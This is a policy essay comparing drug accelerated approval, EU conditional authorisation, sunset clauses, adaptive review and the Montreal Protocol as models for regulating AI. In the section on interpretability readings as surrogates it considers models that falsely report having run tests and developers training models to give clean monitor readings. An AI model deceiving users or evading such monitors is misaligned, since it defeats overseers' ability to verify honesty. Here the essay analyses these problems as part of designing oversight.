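Precision AQ's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of FDA data, covers 291 approvals from 1992 to 2025. Companies had confirmed the benefit in 60% of cases and were still working to confirm it in 26%. The other 14% had been withdrawn. For cancer drugs approved up to 2022, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* gives a median of 3.1 years to confirmation and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

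Confirmation seems to have become faster. According to Precision AQ, it took an average of 57 months for drugs approved up to 2014 and 38 months for those approved later. Part of this improvement is only apparent, because the later average excludes drugs still awaiting confirmation. A drug approved in 2022, for example, could count as confirmed by the end of 2025 only if confirmation took less than four years.

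The pending drugs are also likely to be worse than the confirmed ones. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest, and advised patients and doctors to treat delay as a warning.

In 2022 the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that 35 of 104 applications with unfinished trials had missed at least one original completion date. The worst was nearly 12 years late. By January 2026, *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, by Dardouri and DiStefano, counted 24 overdue studies, with a median delay of 4.6 months and a maximum of just under five years. The two reports count different things, but very long delays seem to have become rarer.

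Even a confirmed benefit may be smaller than patients expect. Between 2013 and 2017, the FDA approved some cancer drugs because they slowed the disease. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that a third of those that later received ordinary approval had not shown longer survival or better quality of life.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The evidence for it came from a trial of 463 women, published in 2003. The trial was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA had to use the timing of birth as a stand-in for their health.

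In 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate. The trial result was also in doubt because the placebo group had done strangely badly, with 55% giving birth before 37 weeks. The researchers had planned for a rate of 37% without treatment, the same rate they then found among the women who took the drug. But new research showed that babies born only a few weeks early were at higher risk than full-term babies, and the FDA accepted the surrogate and approved Makena in February 2011.

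The confirmatory trial ran from 2009 to 2018. Once doctors could prescribe Makena, few American women wanted to risk receiving a placebo, so the company recruited abroad. About 61% of the 1,708 participants were in Russia and Ukraine. The FDA's briefing gives these results:

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| First trial: birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% |
| Confirmatory trial: birth before 37 weeks | 23% | 22% |
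| Confirmatory trial: birth before 35 weeks | 11% | 12% |
| Confirmatory trial: baby died or had a serious complication | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The babies were no healthier, and the drug no longer seemed to delay birth. The original finding about the surrogate may well have been a fluke, so the argument over what it predicted was partly irrelevant.

The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. Witten (2023) records in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* that the manufacturer's new owner, Covis, accepted that the trial had not verified a benefit to babies. But Covis argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, and it wanted to keep selling the drug while it studied those at high risk. The drug centre replied that women at higher risk don't necessarily respond better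 to treatment, and it found no group that had clearly benefited in both trials. Another trial would take about ten years, and American women would be unlikely to join it while they could get the drug from their doctors.

The advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal in October 2022, according to BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Votes 14-1 to Pull Covis' Makena from the Market*. The FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023, 12 years after approving it and 30 months after its drug centre proposed withdrawal. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, spent nearly $700 million on the drug between 2018 and 2021, Medical Economics reported.

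### The powers Congress added in 2022

Congress changed the procedure in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, while patients still have a reason to enrol. The FDA must set the trial's conditions by the approval date, and companies report their progress about every 180 days instead of every year. If the FDA proposes to withdraw an approval, the company gets a meeting with the commissioner, a written appeal and a period for public comment. It can also ask for an advisory committee if none has considered the matter.

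Companies have contested only three withdrawals. Withdrawing approval took 11 months for the cancer drug Avastin, in its use against breast cancer, and 30 months for Makena, both under the old rules. It took seven months for Pepaxto, another cancer drug, under the new rules. One case doesn't prove much, but there is more evidence for starting trials early. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that cancer drugs took an average of three years to reach ordinary approval if the trial had already begun, and 4.9 years if it had not. Some of that gap may be because companies with better drugs start their trials sooner.

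A small company can struggle to fund a trial that must start before approval. Stealth BioTherapeutics had planned to fund its trial of Forzinity, a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living American patients, by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and let enrolment start afterwards.

The new powers also depend on officials being willing to use them. Sarepta's drug Exondys 51 has been on the market since 2016, although the company failed to produce confirmatory data on time. Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the FDA still gave it ordinary approval for some patients. In 2025, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identified problems with three of the 24 drugs it reviewed. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers.

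### Europe's yearly renewal

An American accelerated approval continues unless officials act, whereas the EU's conditional marketing authorisation expires after a year unless it is renewed. The company must apply for each renewal, so officials regularly have to decide whether the drug should stay on the market. The EU grants this authorisation when a drug meets an unmet medical need, its benefits appear to outweigh its risks, the company can probably supply the missing data, and waiting for those data would do more harm than approving the drug without them.

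In the first ten years, from 2006, regulators granted 30 of these authorisations. By the end of that period, 11 had become ordinary authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn 2 for commercial reasons.

A yearly renewal date forces officials to make a decision, but it doesn't guarantee a quick withdrawal, because they can easily decide to allow one more year. The EU authorised Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2014. A trial missed its main goal the following year, but regulators kept renewing the authorisation while the company ran another. That trial also missed its main goal. The EU's drug advisers recommended against renewal in September 2023, and the European Commission followed their advice in March 2025. Patients' families had pleaded to keep the drug, and there were few alternatives.

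### Software updates and sandboxes

Medical software raises another difficulty, because its maker can change it after approval. The December 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make and the tests that each update must pass. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its scan-reading software on images from new scanners and release the update without a new application, as long as the software still finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans.

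The FDA has authorised AI devices with such plans. Its public summaries describe the planned changes and tests, but outsiders can learn little from them about whether the later updates helped patients. The approach suits software with a single purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list in advance everything the next version will be able to do.

The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. If the company follows in good faith the plan it agreed with the authority, the authority won't fine it for breaking the Act, though the company is still liable for any damage. At the end, the company gets a report it can use to help show that its system complies. In a sandbox, unlike in accelerated approval, the company usually gathers the evidence before the product goes on sale.

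The sandboxes are also supposed to teach the regulators. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, point out that one firm's experience is seldom enough to change a rule. National authorities and the EU's AI Office have to combine the results and pass them to the Commission. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because firms and regulators work out what a vague requirement means by trying to apply it. That is probably true, but a small firm has to spend its own money working this out, while its larger competitors have the resources to wait.

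Sandboxes have produced few results so far. The Act originally required every member state to have one running by August 2026, but the EU amended the sandbox rules in the 2026 Digital Omnibus. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025 and publishing guides based on the work. The guides may help firms comply, but they don't show whether the systems treated people better afterwards.

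### An interpretability reading as a surrogate

An AI version of accelerated approval could use an interpretability reading as the surrogate and the model's behaviour in use as the outcome. Suppose a tool reads a model's activations during thousands of test conversations and rarely finds signs of concealment. A regulator who thinks such readings are reasonably likely to predict honest behaviour lets the developer release the model for a year while running a confirmatory study.

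The study would need a measure of honesty that doesn't rely on the tool. Reviewers who had not seen the tool's readings could compare what the model told users with records of what it did, checking, for example, whether it had run the tests it reported. If false reports were much more common in the conversations the tool had flagged than in the others, the readings would have some predictive value.

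The developer could then suppress the internal pattern in a randomly chosen half of conversations and see whether false reports became rarer there. This would help show whether the pattern contributes to the deception or merely accompanies it. In a similar experiment, Anthropic suppressed signals of test awareness and looked for changes in behaviour.

Such a study would be easier to run than Makena's in some ways. The developer can give the same request to altered and unaltered copies of a model and get results within days, without asking a patient to accept a placebo. But to be 95% confident that the model deceives users in fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged conversations, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 of them and find no deception. They may also miss a skilful lie, which is harder to recognise than the deaths a drug trial can count.

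A developer can train a model to produce clean readings, whereas a drug company can't make a tumour look smaller on a scan than it is. As with the 2030 deadline for detecting deception, the regulator would have to forbid such training or check the model with a second tool that the developer had never seen.

### Fast models and lasting harms

Cancer drugs took a median of about three years to confirm, but AI developers replace their models within months, so a model could be replaced before its study was finished. A regulator could instead confirm the tool across many models, until it was as well established a surrogate as LDL cholesterol. The regulator could then use a change control plan to specify which updates needed a new study.

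The approval of Exondys 51 shows the risk of using a surrogate measure from one setting in another. The drug helps patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make a shortened form of a missing protein, dystrophin. Scientists knew that people with a milder disease typically had 10–50% of the normal level, and key FDA staff wanted to see at least 10%. The drug produced less than 1%, and the FDA approved it anyway. A measurement that predicts honesty in small models may likewise be a poor guide to honesty in a larger one. The regulator should at least set the passing score before seeing the result.

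Accelerated approval also means accepting that some products will fail. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports 102 cancer drug uses that won ordinary approval and 31 that were withdrawn. Multiplying each count by its median time gives about 316 years of earlier access to successful drugs and 119 years on the market for failed ones. On those numbers, early approval was worthwhile unless a failed drug did more than about 2.7 times as much harm in a year as a successful one did good. The calculation is crude because it ignores pending drugs and assumes that every drug had the same number of patients. A failed drug mainly harms the people who take it, but one very dangerous AI model could harm people who never used it and do more damage than all the successful models could make up for.

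Provisional approval is therefore a poor fit for catastrophic risks. It suits harms that officials can notice and stop, such as biased hiring decisions or false reports to users. It also works only if the developer keeps control of the model, because anyone can keep copying published weights after approval is withdrawn. When the FDA withdrew Makena, by contrast, doctors could still use the stock they had, but it would eventually run out.

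A statute could put these limits into the permission itself:

"The regulator may permit a model for 12 months on the basis of internal readings, if a confirmatory study has begun and its measure of success is fixed. The developer must not release the weights. Permission ends after 12 months unless the regulator finds that the study has confirmed the readings."

If the readings work and the study can verify them, the developer gets ordinary permission. If they work only for some uses, the regulator can limit the permission to those. If they fail, the model comes off the market within a year, provided officials act on the result. The hardest case is again a method that works but nobody can verify, because the study will end without an answer. The clause would then remove a safe model that businesses had spent a year building into their products, and those businesses would press the regulator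 for one more year, as Translarna's patients did.

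## Expiry dates on laws, duties and exemptions

A law can have an expiry date, or sunset clause, just as a drug's authorisation can. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, since it can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one. But passing any law is difficult, so this default often decides whether a law stays in force.

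The first US Congress argued over whether an early customs law should expire, and James Madison won an expiry date for it. Elbridge Gerry warned that without one, the president or a single house could block the law's repeal. But an expiry date also allows the president or a single house to end a law by blocking its renewal.

### What expires and who has to act

Suppose a lending law requires a person to re-examine every automated refusal, lets a regulator charge lenders for inspections, and exempts lenders that use an approved bias audit. Its drafters could attach the expiry date to any of these:

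- If the whole law expires, borrowers lose all its protections unless their supporters win a vote.
- If only the review duty expires, borrowers lose the reviewers but keep the rest.
- If the regulator's power to charge fees expires, lenders still owe every duty, but nobody may be left to check on them.
- If the exemption expires, the exempt lenders have to hire reviewers unless they get it renewed.

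It is much safer to make lenders ask for a renewal than to rely on borrowers to do so. Lenders are few and know when the expiry date is coming, but the people who will be wrongly refused loans after it don't yet know they will be affected.

Sunsetting an exemption increases regulation, though the word "sunset" can suggest deregulation. For example, a draft AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes a "Sunset Section 230 Act", which would repeal the provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

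### Drug user fees

Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees for reviewing their applications, but Congress authorizes the fees for only five years at a time. They made up over 70% of the agency's budget for human drugs in fiscal 2025, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate in private and send Congress a letter setting out what the agency will do with the money. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the latest draft, which was published in August 2026 and covers the five years from October 2027.

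Only the FDA's power to collect fees expires. If it lapsed, companies would still need approval to sell a drug, but the agency might not have the staff to give it. In 2022 the FDA had enough fee money left for about five weeks beyond the deadline, and Endpoints News' *With drug pricing almost done, Congress looks to wrap up FDA user fee legislation* warned that thousands of reviewers could lose their jobs. Congress renewed the fees on the last day. Companies therefore have a strong reason to want their regulator funded. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) urges Congress to act well before September 2027. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that, after the November 2026 elections, a senior FDA official expected the results to make little difference to the renewal.

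The deadline also gives Congress a regular occasion to revise drug law. The Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that each renewal up to 2007 dealt with issues that earlier versions had missed or not needed to cover. The 2007 package, for example, let the FDA require safety studies of drugs already on sale. But a deadline can also lead Congress to drop reforms. In 2022 the House included new FDA powers over accelerated approval in its renewal bill. Congress left them out to renew the fees in time, then passed them separately in December.

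The main worry is that repeated renegotiation gives companies more influence over the FDA. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites earlier research suggesting that it has done so and has lowered standards of evidence. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the companies' negotiators also questioned how the agency spends their fees, asking why payroll spending had risen in a year of staff cuts. Patient groups have had their own meetings with the FDA since 2003, but they don't take part in the main negotiation. The Chamber of Commerce replies that the programme has cut the time for an ordinary review from over 29 months to 12, which helps patients as well as companies. Reviews could have become faster while companies gained influence and standards fell. An AI regulator that depended on renewable fees from a handful of developers would probably face more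 pressure than the FDA, because each developer would pay a larger share.

### Hazardous substances in electronics

The EU's RoHS directive restricts lead, mercury and other hazardous substances in electrical equipment. Manufacturers can get exemptions where replacing the substance is scientifically or technically impracticable, where the substitutes are unreliable, or where they would probably do more harm than good. An exemption lasts at most five years for most products, or seven for medical devices and measuring instruments. Applications to renew it are due at least 18 months before it expires.

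This approach suits problems where a technical fix may or may not arrive. The ban is permanent, and firms that want to keep using the substance have to explain why they still can't replace it. Legislators could similarly require lenders to explain decisions using a model's internals, but exempt large neural networks for five years at a time, as long as lenders could show that no workable method existed. The exemption would continue if interpretability failed and end without a new law if it succeeded.

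The weak point is that exemptions can outlast their expiry dates when officials are slow. If a firm applies for renewal on time, its exemption stays valid until the Commission decides, however long that takes, and for another 12 to 18 months after a refusal. Exemptions for mercury in most ordinary fluorescent lamps were due to end in July 2016. Manufacturers applied for renewal in January 2015, but the Commission did not publish its refusal until February 2022. The last common fluorescent tubes lost their exemption in August 2023, seven years after the original date, although LED replacements had been on sale for years. It would be unfair to punish a firm for the Commission's delay, but under this rule a manufacturer loses nothing when the Commission is late.

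### Reviews of American state agencies

Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976, and about half the states soon had one. The laws mostly applied to agencies and licensing boards. In Texas, an agency evaluates itself, then the staff of a special commission analyze it separately. The commission holds public hearings and makes recommendations to the legislature. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) counts 13 Texas bodies that went through this review in 2024 and 2025. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to add a similar default to energy regulations, as Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Long-Standing Texas Act* (2025) explains.

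Most agencies survive sunset review. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) covers 505 reviews from 11 states, of which 104 (21%) ended in elimination. Ohio, which reviews many minor committees, accounted for 79 of the eliminations. Without Ohio, the share was about 11%. Legislators often changed the agencies they kept. For instance, Maryland replaced its board for electrolysis (hair removal) with a committee under the nursing board because there were too few licence holders to fund it.

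A review can take several thousand hours of work. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study that estimated Texas spent $28.6 million on reviews over 27 years and saved $783.7 million, or about $27 for every dollar spent. But they also cite a comparison between states in which sunset laws made no statistically significant difference to spending. The savings from reviews may have been too small to show up in a whole state's budget, or Texas may have counted savings it would have made anyway.

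Jones and Quandt make a much larger claim in a newer study, summarised in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. They link sunset laws to a 27% rise in a state's economic output per person within ten years. That is hard to believe, because the laws mostly led to reviews of agencies and licensing boards. The estimate falls when the researchers drop states that lack a good comparison, and Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, which promotes sunset laws. Still, it makes sense that the gains taper off after about five years, because a first round of reviews can clear out agencies that nobody needs, and the remaining agencies then learn how to get through the next one.

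Texas also shows how a review deadline can get drawn into other political disputes. In 2017 the legislature finished its regular session without renewing the state's medical board, partly because a senior politician held up the bill to force a special session on unrelated issues. Legislators renewed the board in that special session. Two years later they failed to agree on the plumbing board, and the governor kept it open using emergency powers still in effect after a hurricane.

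### Whether legislators use the evidence

Temporary laws expire more often than their reputation suggests. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that most of the temporary Israeli laws in the study had expired. Temporary laws rose from 3.5% of all laws in Israel's first parliament to 15.4% in its nineteenth. But the findings challenged the idea that legislators use such laws to experiment and learn.

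Gersen argues that temporary laws are a good response to newly recognised risks, because deciding in stages lets legislators use new information and gives early panic time to fade. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, disagrees, arguing that problems in the legislative process cancel the supposed benefits and that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

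The usefulness of an expiry date depends largely on whether anyone collects evidence before the vote. *Constitutional sunsets and experimental legislation* (Ranchordás, 2014) considers sunset clauses alongside experimental laws, which test a rule for a limited time and often in a limited area. A legislature could require human reviewers in some regions and compare refusals there with refusals elsewhere, and it would learn far more than from an expiry date alone. Ranchordás has also argued that legal certainty doesn't require laws to stay the same forever. The German review *Evidenzbasierte Gesetzgebung* called the book a stimulus to legal debate, but one with empirical weaknesses. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that agencies' inspectors general compare the predicted costs and benefits of US federal regulations with the actual ones, starting with a pilot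 study.

### The argument over default expiry

Supporters of default expiry for AI laws worry most about rules that outlive their purpose. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) write in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, published in Lawfare, that a sunset clause "flips the burden of proof", because a rule lapses unless evidence justifies renewing it. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, in the Harvard JOLT Digest, gives the example of a rule that truckers must place warning triangles behind a stopped truck, when a driverless truck has nobody to put them out.

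Frazier admits that sunset clauses often disappoint. Legislators may promise a careful review to win votes, then make the law permanent without one. Frazier proposes setting the criteria in advance and having university researchers assess the law against them. This would give legislators better evidence, but it wouldn't make a divided legislature vote.

A duty with an expiry date can lapse through deadlock even when almost everybody supports it. American rules on security at high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and two years later Congress still had not restored them. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on the permanent law that applies again if the temporary one lapses. Legislators who can block a renewal will do so if they prefer the permanent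 law. A drafter should therefore ask who would be content with that law.

The choice between an expiry date and a permanent duty depends partly on how often legislators would miss a needed renewal or a needed repeal. Suppose reviewers cost lenders 20 a year and prevent 60 a year in harm if debiasing fails, but none if it works. Wrongly ending the duty then loses 40 a year, and wrongly keeping it loses 20. If debiasing is as likely to work as to fail, an expiry date is better only if legislators are less than half as likely to miss a needed renewal as a needed repeal. If they would miss 80% of needed repeals and 20% of needed renewals, the expiry date is clearly better. If they would miss 50% of needed renewals and still miss 80% of needed repeals, the permanent duty is slightly better. A larger or irreversible harm would favour the permanent duty much more strongly.

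Renewal also invites lobbying. Gersen notes that a series of short-term deals can be worth more to legislators than one permanent deal, because interest groups have to lobby again at each renewal. Permanent laws attract lobbying too, but when a law has an expiry date, interest groups know in advance when to spend their money.

A short expiry date can also discourage companies from investing in better ways to comply. Suppose a lender can hire temporary reviewers for $1 million a year, or spend $3 million on a better review system that costs $200,000 a year to run. The system pays for itself in three years and nine months. If the duty has ten years left, the lender should build the system, but if it has three, temporary staff are cheaper unless the lender expects a renewal. If legislators keep renewing the duty for two years at a time, it could last for decades without a cautious lender ever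 being sure enough to build the system.

### Expiry dates in AI bills

Utah's 2024 AI act, which made some businesses disclose their use of generative AI, was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators narrowed the disclosure duty that spring and extended the act to July 2027. The expiry date prompted them to revise the act after only about a year, before they had much evidence to base the changes on.

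The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, so legislators would have several years of test results before deciding whether to renew the programme.

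But the bill's expiry date applies only to the programme, not to the ban on releasing a model without taking part. If Congress let the programme lapse, developers would still have to join it, even though it no longer existed. A court would probably decide that the duty had ended too, because otherwise every new model above the threshold would be banned. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

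Senator Ted Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let companies ask the White House science office for temporary waivers from federal regulations that stood in the way of an AI product. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a total of ten years. The office's director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to put things right. The company would have to report any harm and describe the benefits, but unlike a manufacturer under RoHS, it would not have to prove that it still needed the waiver.

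The whole waiver programme would end 12 years after it began. Each year until then, the director would send Congress a list of regulations to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. A temporary exemption could therefore become permanent. That would be reasonable if someone had checked carefully for harm, but most of the evidence would come from the companies holding the waivers. Neither Senate bill had become law by February 2026.

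### A duty that expires in 2030

Suppose a legislature expects bias audits to improve and passes this rule:

"Until 31 December 2030, a lender must have a trained employee re-examine every automated refusal."

If the audits work and outsiders can verify them, lenders stop paying for reviewers they don't need. But the expiry doesn't require anyone to use an audit, so a careless lender could drop the reviewers and put nothing in their place. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but a rejected applicant would have to prove a case.

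If the audits work but nobody can verify that they do, borrowers are no worse off at lenders that use them. However, legislators can't know this when they decide whether to renew the duty.

If the audits work for, say, personal loans but not small-business loans, legislators should keep the reviewers only for small-business loans. That takes a new bill with a new definition, which is harder to pass than a simple extension. If the bill doesn't pass before the duty expires, the duty ends for both kinds of loan.

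If the audits fail, biased refusals go unreviewed from 1 January 2031 unless the supporters of the duty can win a vote.

The legislature could instead make the duty permanent and put the date on an exemption:

"A lender must have a trained employee review every automated refusal. A lender whose bias audit the regulator has approved is exempt until 31 December 2030. The regulator may renew the exemption for any type of loan if the lender shows that its audit catches at least as many wrongful refusals as reviewers would."

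Now a lender with a good audit has to keep using it to stay exempt. If audits work only for personal loans, the regulator can renew the exemption for those and let it lapse for business loans, without a new law. If audits fail, the reviewers return without any action by the legislature. The design does worse when audits work but nobody can verify that they do, since lenders then have to hire reviewers they don't need and will pass some of the expense on to borrowers.

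The regulator could also be as slow as the Commission was with fluorescent lamps. The law could allow one six-month extension for a late decision, after which the exemption would end. Lenders would reasonably object that they were suffering for the regulator's delay, but they would also press it to decide.

A lender could collect the evidence for renewal by having reviewers keep checking a random tenth of its refusals, then seeing whether the audit caught the mistakes they found. That would cost roughly a tenth as much as reviewing every refusal, and the lender would still have some trained reviewers if it lost the exemption.

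## Scheduled review and the power to amend

An expiry date makes legislators vote again on a set day, whether or not anyone has learned anything by then. Adaptive regulation tries to put the learning first. Its drafters design a rule from the start so that officials can monitor it, review it and change it as evidence arrives. The work runs in a cycle:

1. Someone monitors the risk, the rule and the technical fix. Lenders might report every quarter how many wrongful refusals their bias audits caught.
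2. A condition for review is met. It can be a date, a measured level or an event such as a serious incident.
3. A named body compares the evidence with a standard and decides whether the rule should change.
4. The regulator or the legislature amends the rule, and the monitoring continues.

A law that provides only for the first three steps produces reports, which legislators can ignore.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. It gives four reasons why these technologies are hard to regulate: officials know little at first, the technology keeps changing, the outcomes may be extreme, and people may evade a rule or turn against it. Regular review deals well with the first two. It does little about extreme outcomes,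 because the first clear evidence may be a catastrophe, so the paper recommends working through possible scenarios beforehand. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that the case for a strong measure can weaken as evidence accumulates. For example, closing borders helps most at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least.

### Branches written in advance and powers to amend

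A legislature can write alternative provisions into the statute itself. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes laws structured like the decision trees used in machine learning. Provisions such as extra unemployment benefits would take effect if AI destroyed jobs, and others, such as better sick leave, if it created them. Some provisions would be sliding scales, with safety duties that grow as models become more powerful.

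A sliding scale could also follow the progress of a technical fix. Suppose a law requires lenders to catch 90% of wrongful refusals. A bias audit checks every refusal and catches a share d of the wrongful ones. Employees then re-examine a random share s of the refusals that the audit passed, and catch every mistake they see. Together they catch d + (1 − d)s, so the law can set

s = (0.9 − d) / (1 − d)

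If the audit catches 60% of wrongful refusals (d = 0.6), employees must re-examine 75% of the refusals it passed. If it catches 80%, they must re-examine half, and if it catches 90%, none. A lender that can't prove its audit works is assigned a d of zero and must re-examine 90%. The burden falls as debiasing and auditing improve, without a vote to amend the rule. But the lender will want to measure d on easy cases, so someone else should choose the test cases.

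Skladany argues that branches also give developers stability, because they know in advance how the law will respond. But legislators can only write branches for futures they have imagined, and the AI Act's drafters at first wrote none for general-purpose models.

A power to amend handles surprises better than a formula. The lending law could let the regulator set the share for re-examination anywhere between 5% and 90%, after publishing its evidence. Lenders would know only the range in advance, and would lobby over the number. A drafter can combine the two by making the formula the default and letting the regulator depart from it for stated reasons.

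Laws that grant such powers seldom specify what should prompt their use. Kolt and colleagues compared four AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the EU, and none specified what information would lead to a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. The AI Act does list factors for adding a high-risk use, such as how severe and reversible the harm is, but it doesn't set thresholds for them.

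### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it only required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But it also required its parties to reassess the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. One panel reports regularly on the technical fix by assessing whether substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost.

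The parties can then adjust the cuts for any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996, both times without a new treaty.

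Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022. The fast procedure is therefore limited to changing numbers for chemicals already on the list, which is similar to a regulator changing a compute threshold.

The treaty had advantages that AI law lacks. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and the parties could exempt essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, until a substitute was ready. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring the air instead of relying on factories' reports. In 2018 they announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers later used air samples to trace much of the increase to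 eastern China, and emissions then fell. Regulators have no comparable way to check whether an AI model has a hidden motive.

### Air quality standards

The US Clean Air Act has a more ordinary review clause. Since 1977 it has required the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years, with the first review due by the end of 1980, and with advice from an independent scientific committee. The table gives the years in which the agency set, revised or formally kept three of the standards.

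| Pollutant | Decisions | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14 years |
| Fine and coarse particles | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 10 years |
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30 years |

The first particle decision came more than six years after the deadline. A good deal of the delay is due to the default, which keeps the old standard in force when the EPA is late. The industries it covers lose nothing, but the delay harms people breathing the air, whose remedy is to sue. The EPA reviewed the lead limit after a Missouri environmental group sued, and eventually cut it by 90%.

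Reviewing a standard is slow even for a willing agency, because its staff have to assess a large body of health research and then defend their decision in court. The reviews have still been useful. Most of the decisions in the table that changed a standard tightened it, but in 1979 the EPA relaxed its ozone limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million. A review date alone gets an agency to review a rule eventually, but the delay is a serious weakness when developers replace their AI models within months.

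### A ban if the agency is late

Congress tried a harsher default in 1984, when it amended the law on hazardous waste. It had little trust in the EPA, whose head had resigned the year before during a scandal over toxic waste. The amendments required the agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes in stages. Firms could bury a waste once they had treated it to the EPA's standard, but if the agency missed its deadline for setting one, they mostly could not bury that waste.

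Two of the middle deadlines, in 1988 and 1989, had a milder default. Firms could still use landfills that met certain technical requirements if they certified that no practical treatment was available. The full ban would apply to any listed waste that still had no standard on 8 May 1990. The EPA signed the last major rule that day.

These provisions, known as "hammers", gave companies a reason to want the agency to finish its rules. A company waiting for an air quality review gains from delay, but one about to lose its landfill will press the EPA for a standard and supply the data to write it. The EPA worked in haste, however, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the last rule, which had let firms dilute some wastes without properly treating the toxic chemicals in them.

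An AI law could borrow the idea:

"If the regulator has not published a test for bias audits by 1 January 2029, lenders must have an employee re-examine every automated refusal until it publishes one."

This would work if a good test were possible and the regulator were only slow. In 1984 engineers already knew how to burn or neutralise many wastes, so the EPA mainly had to choose the limits, and it could delay a ban by up to two years where the country had too little treatment capacity. If the law required a test for hidden motives, the regulator might miss the date because nobody knew how to write one. Under a hammer, developers would then be penalised for a gap in the science. That may be acceptable for a very dangerous model, but since it would be a ban, legislators should debate it as one.

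### Review clauses in EU digital law

Between 2022 and 2024 the EU adopted eight major laws on the digital economy, covering subjects from online platforms to computer chips. Nearly all require reviews, usually every three to five years, but few define what the reviewers should measure. The main exceptions are the AI Act and the Chips Act, which lists indicators such as private investment and training results. Even under the Chips Act, a bad figure is included in an annual report but doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the law.

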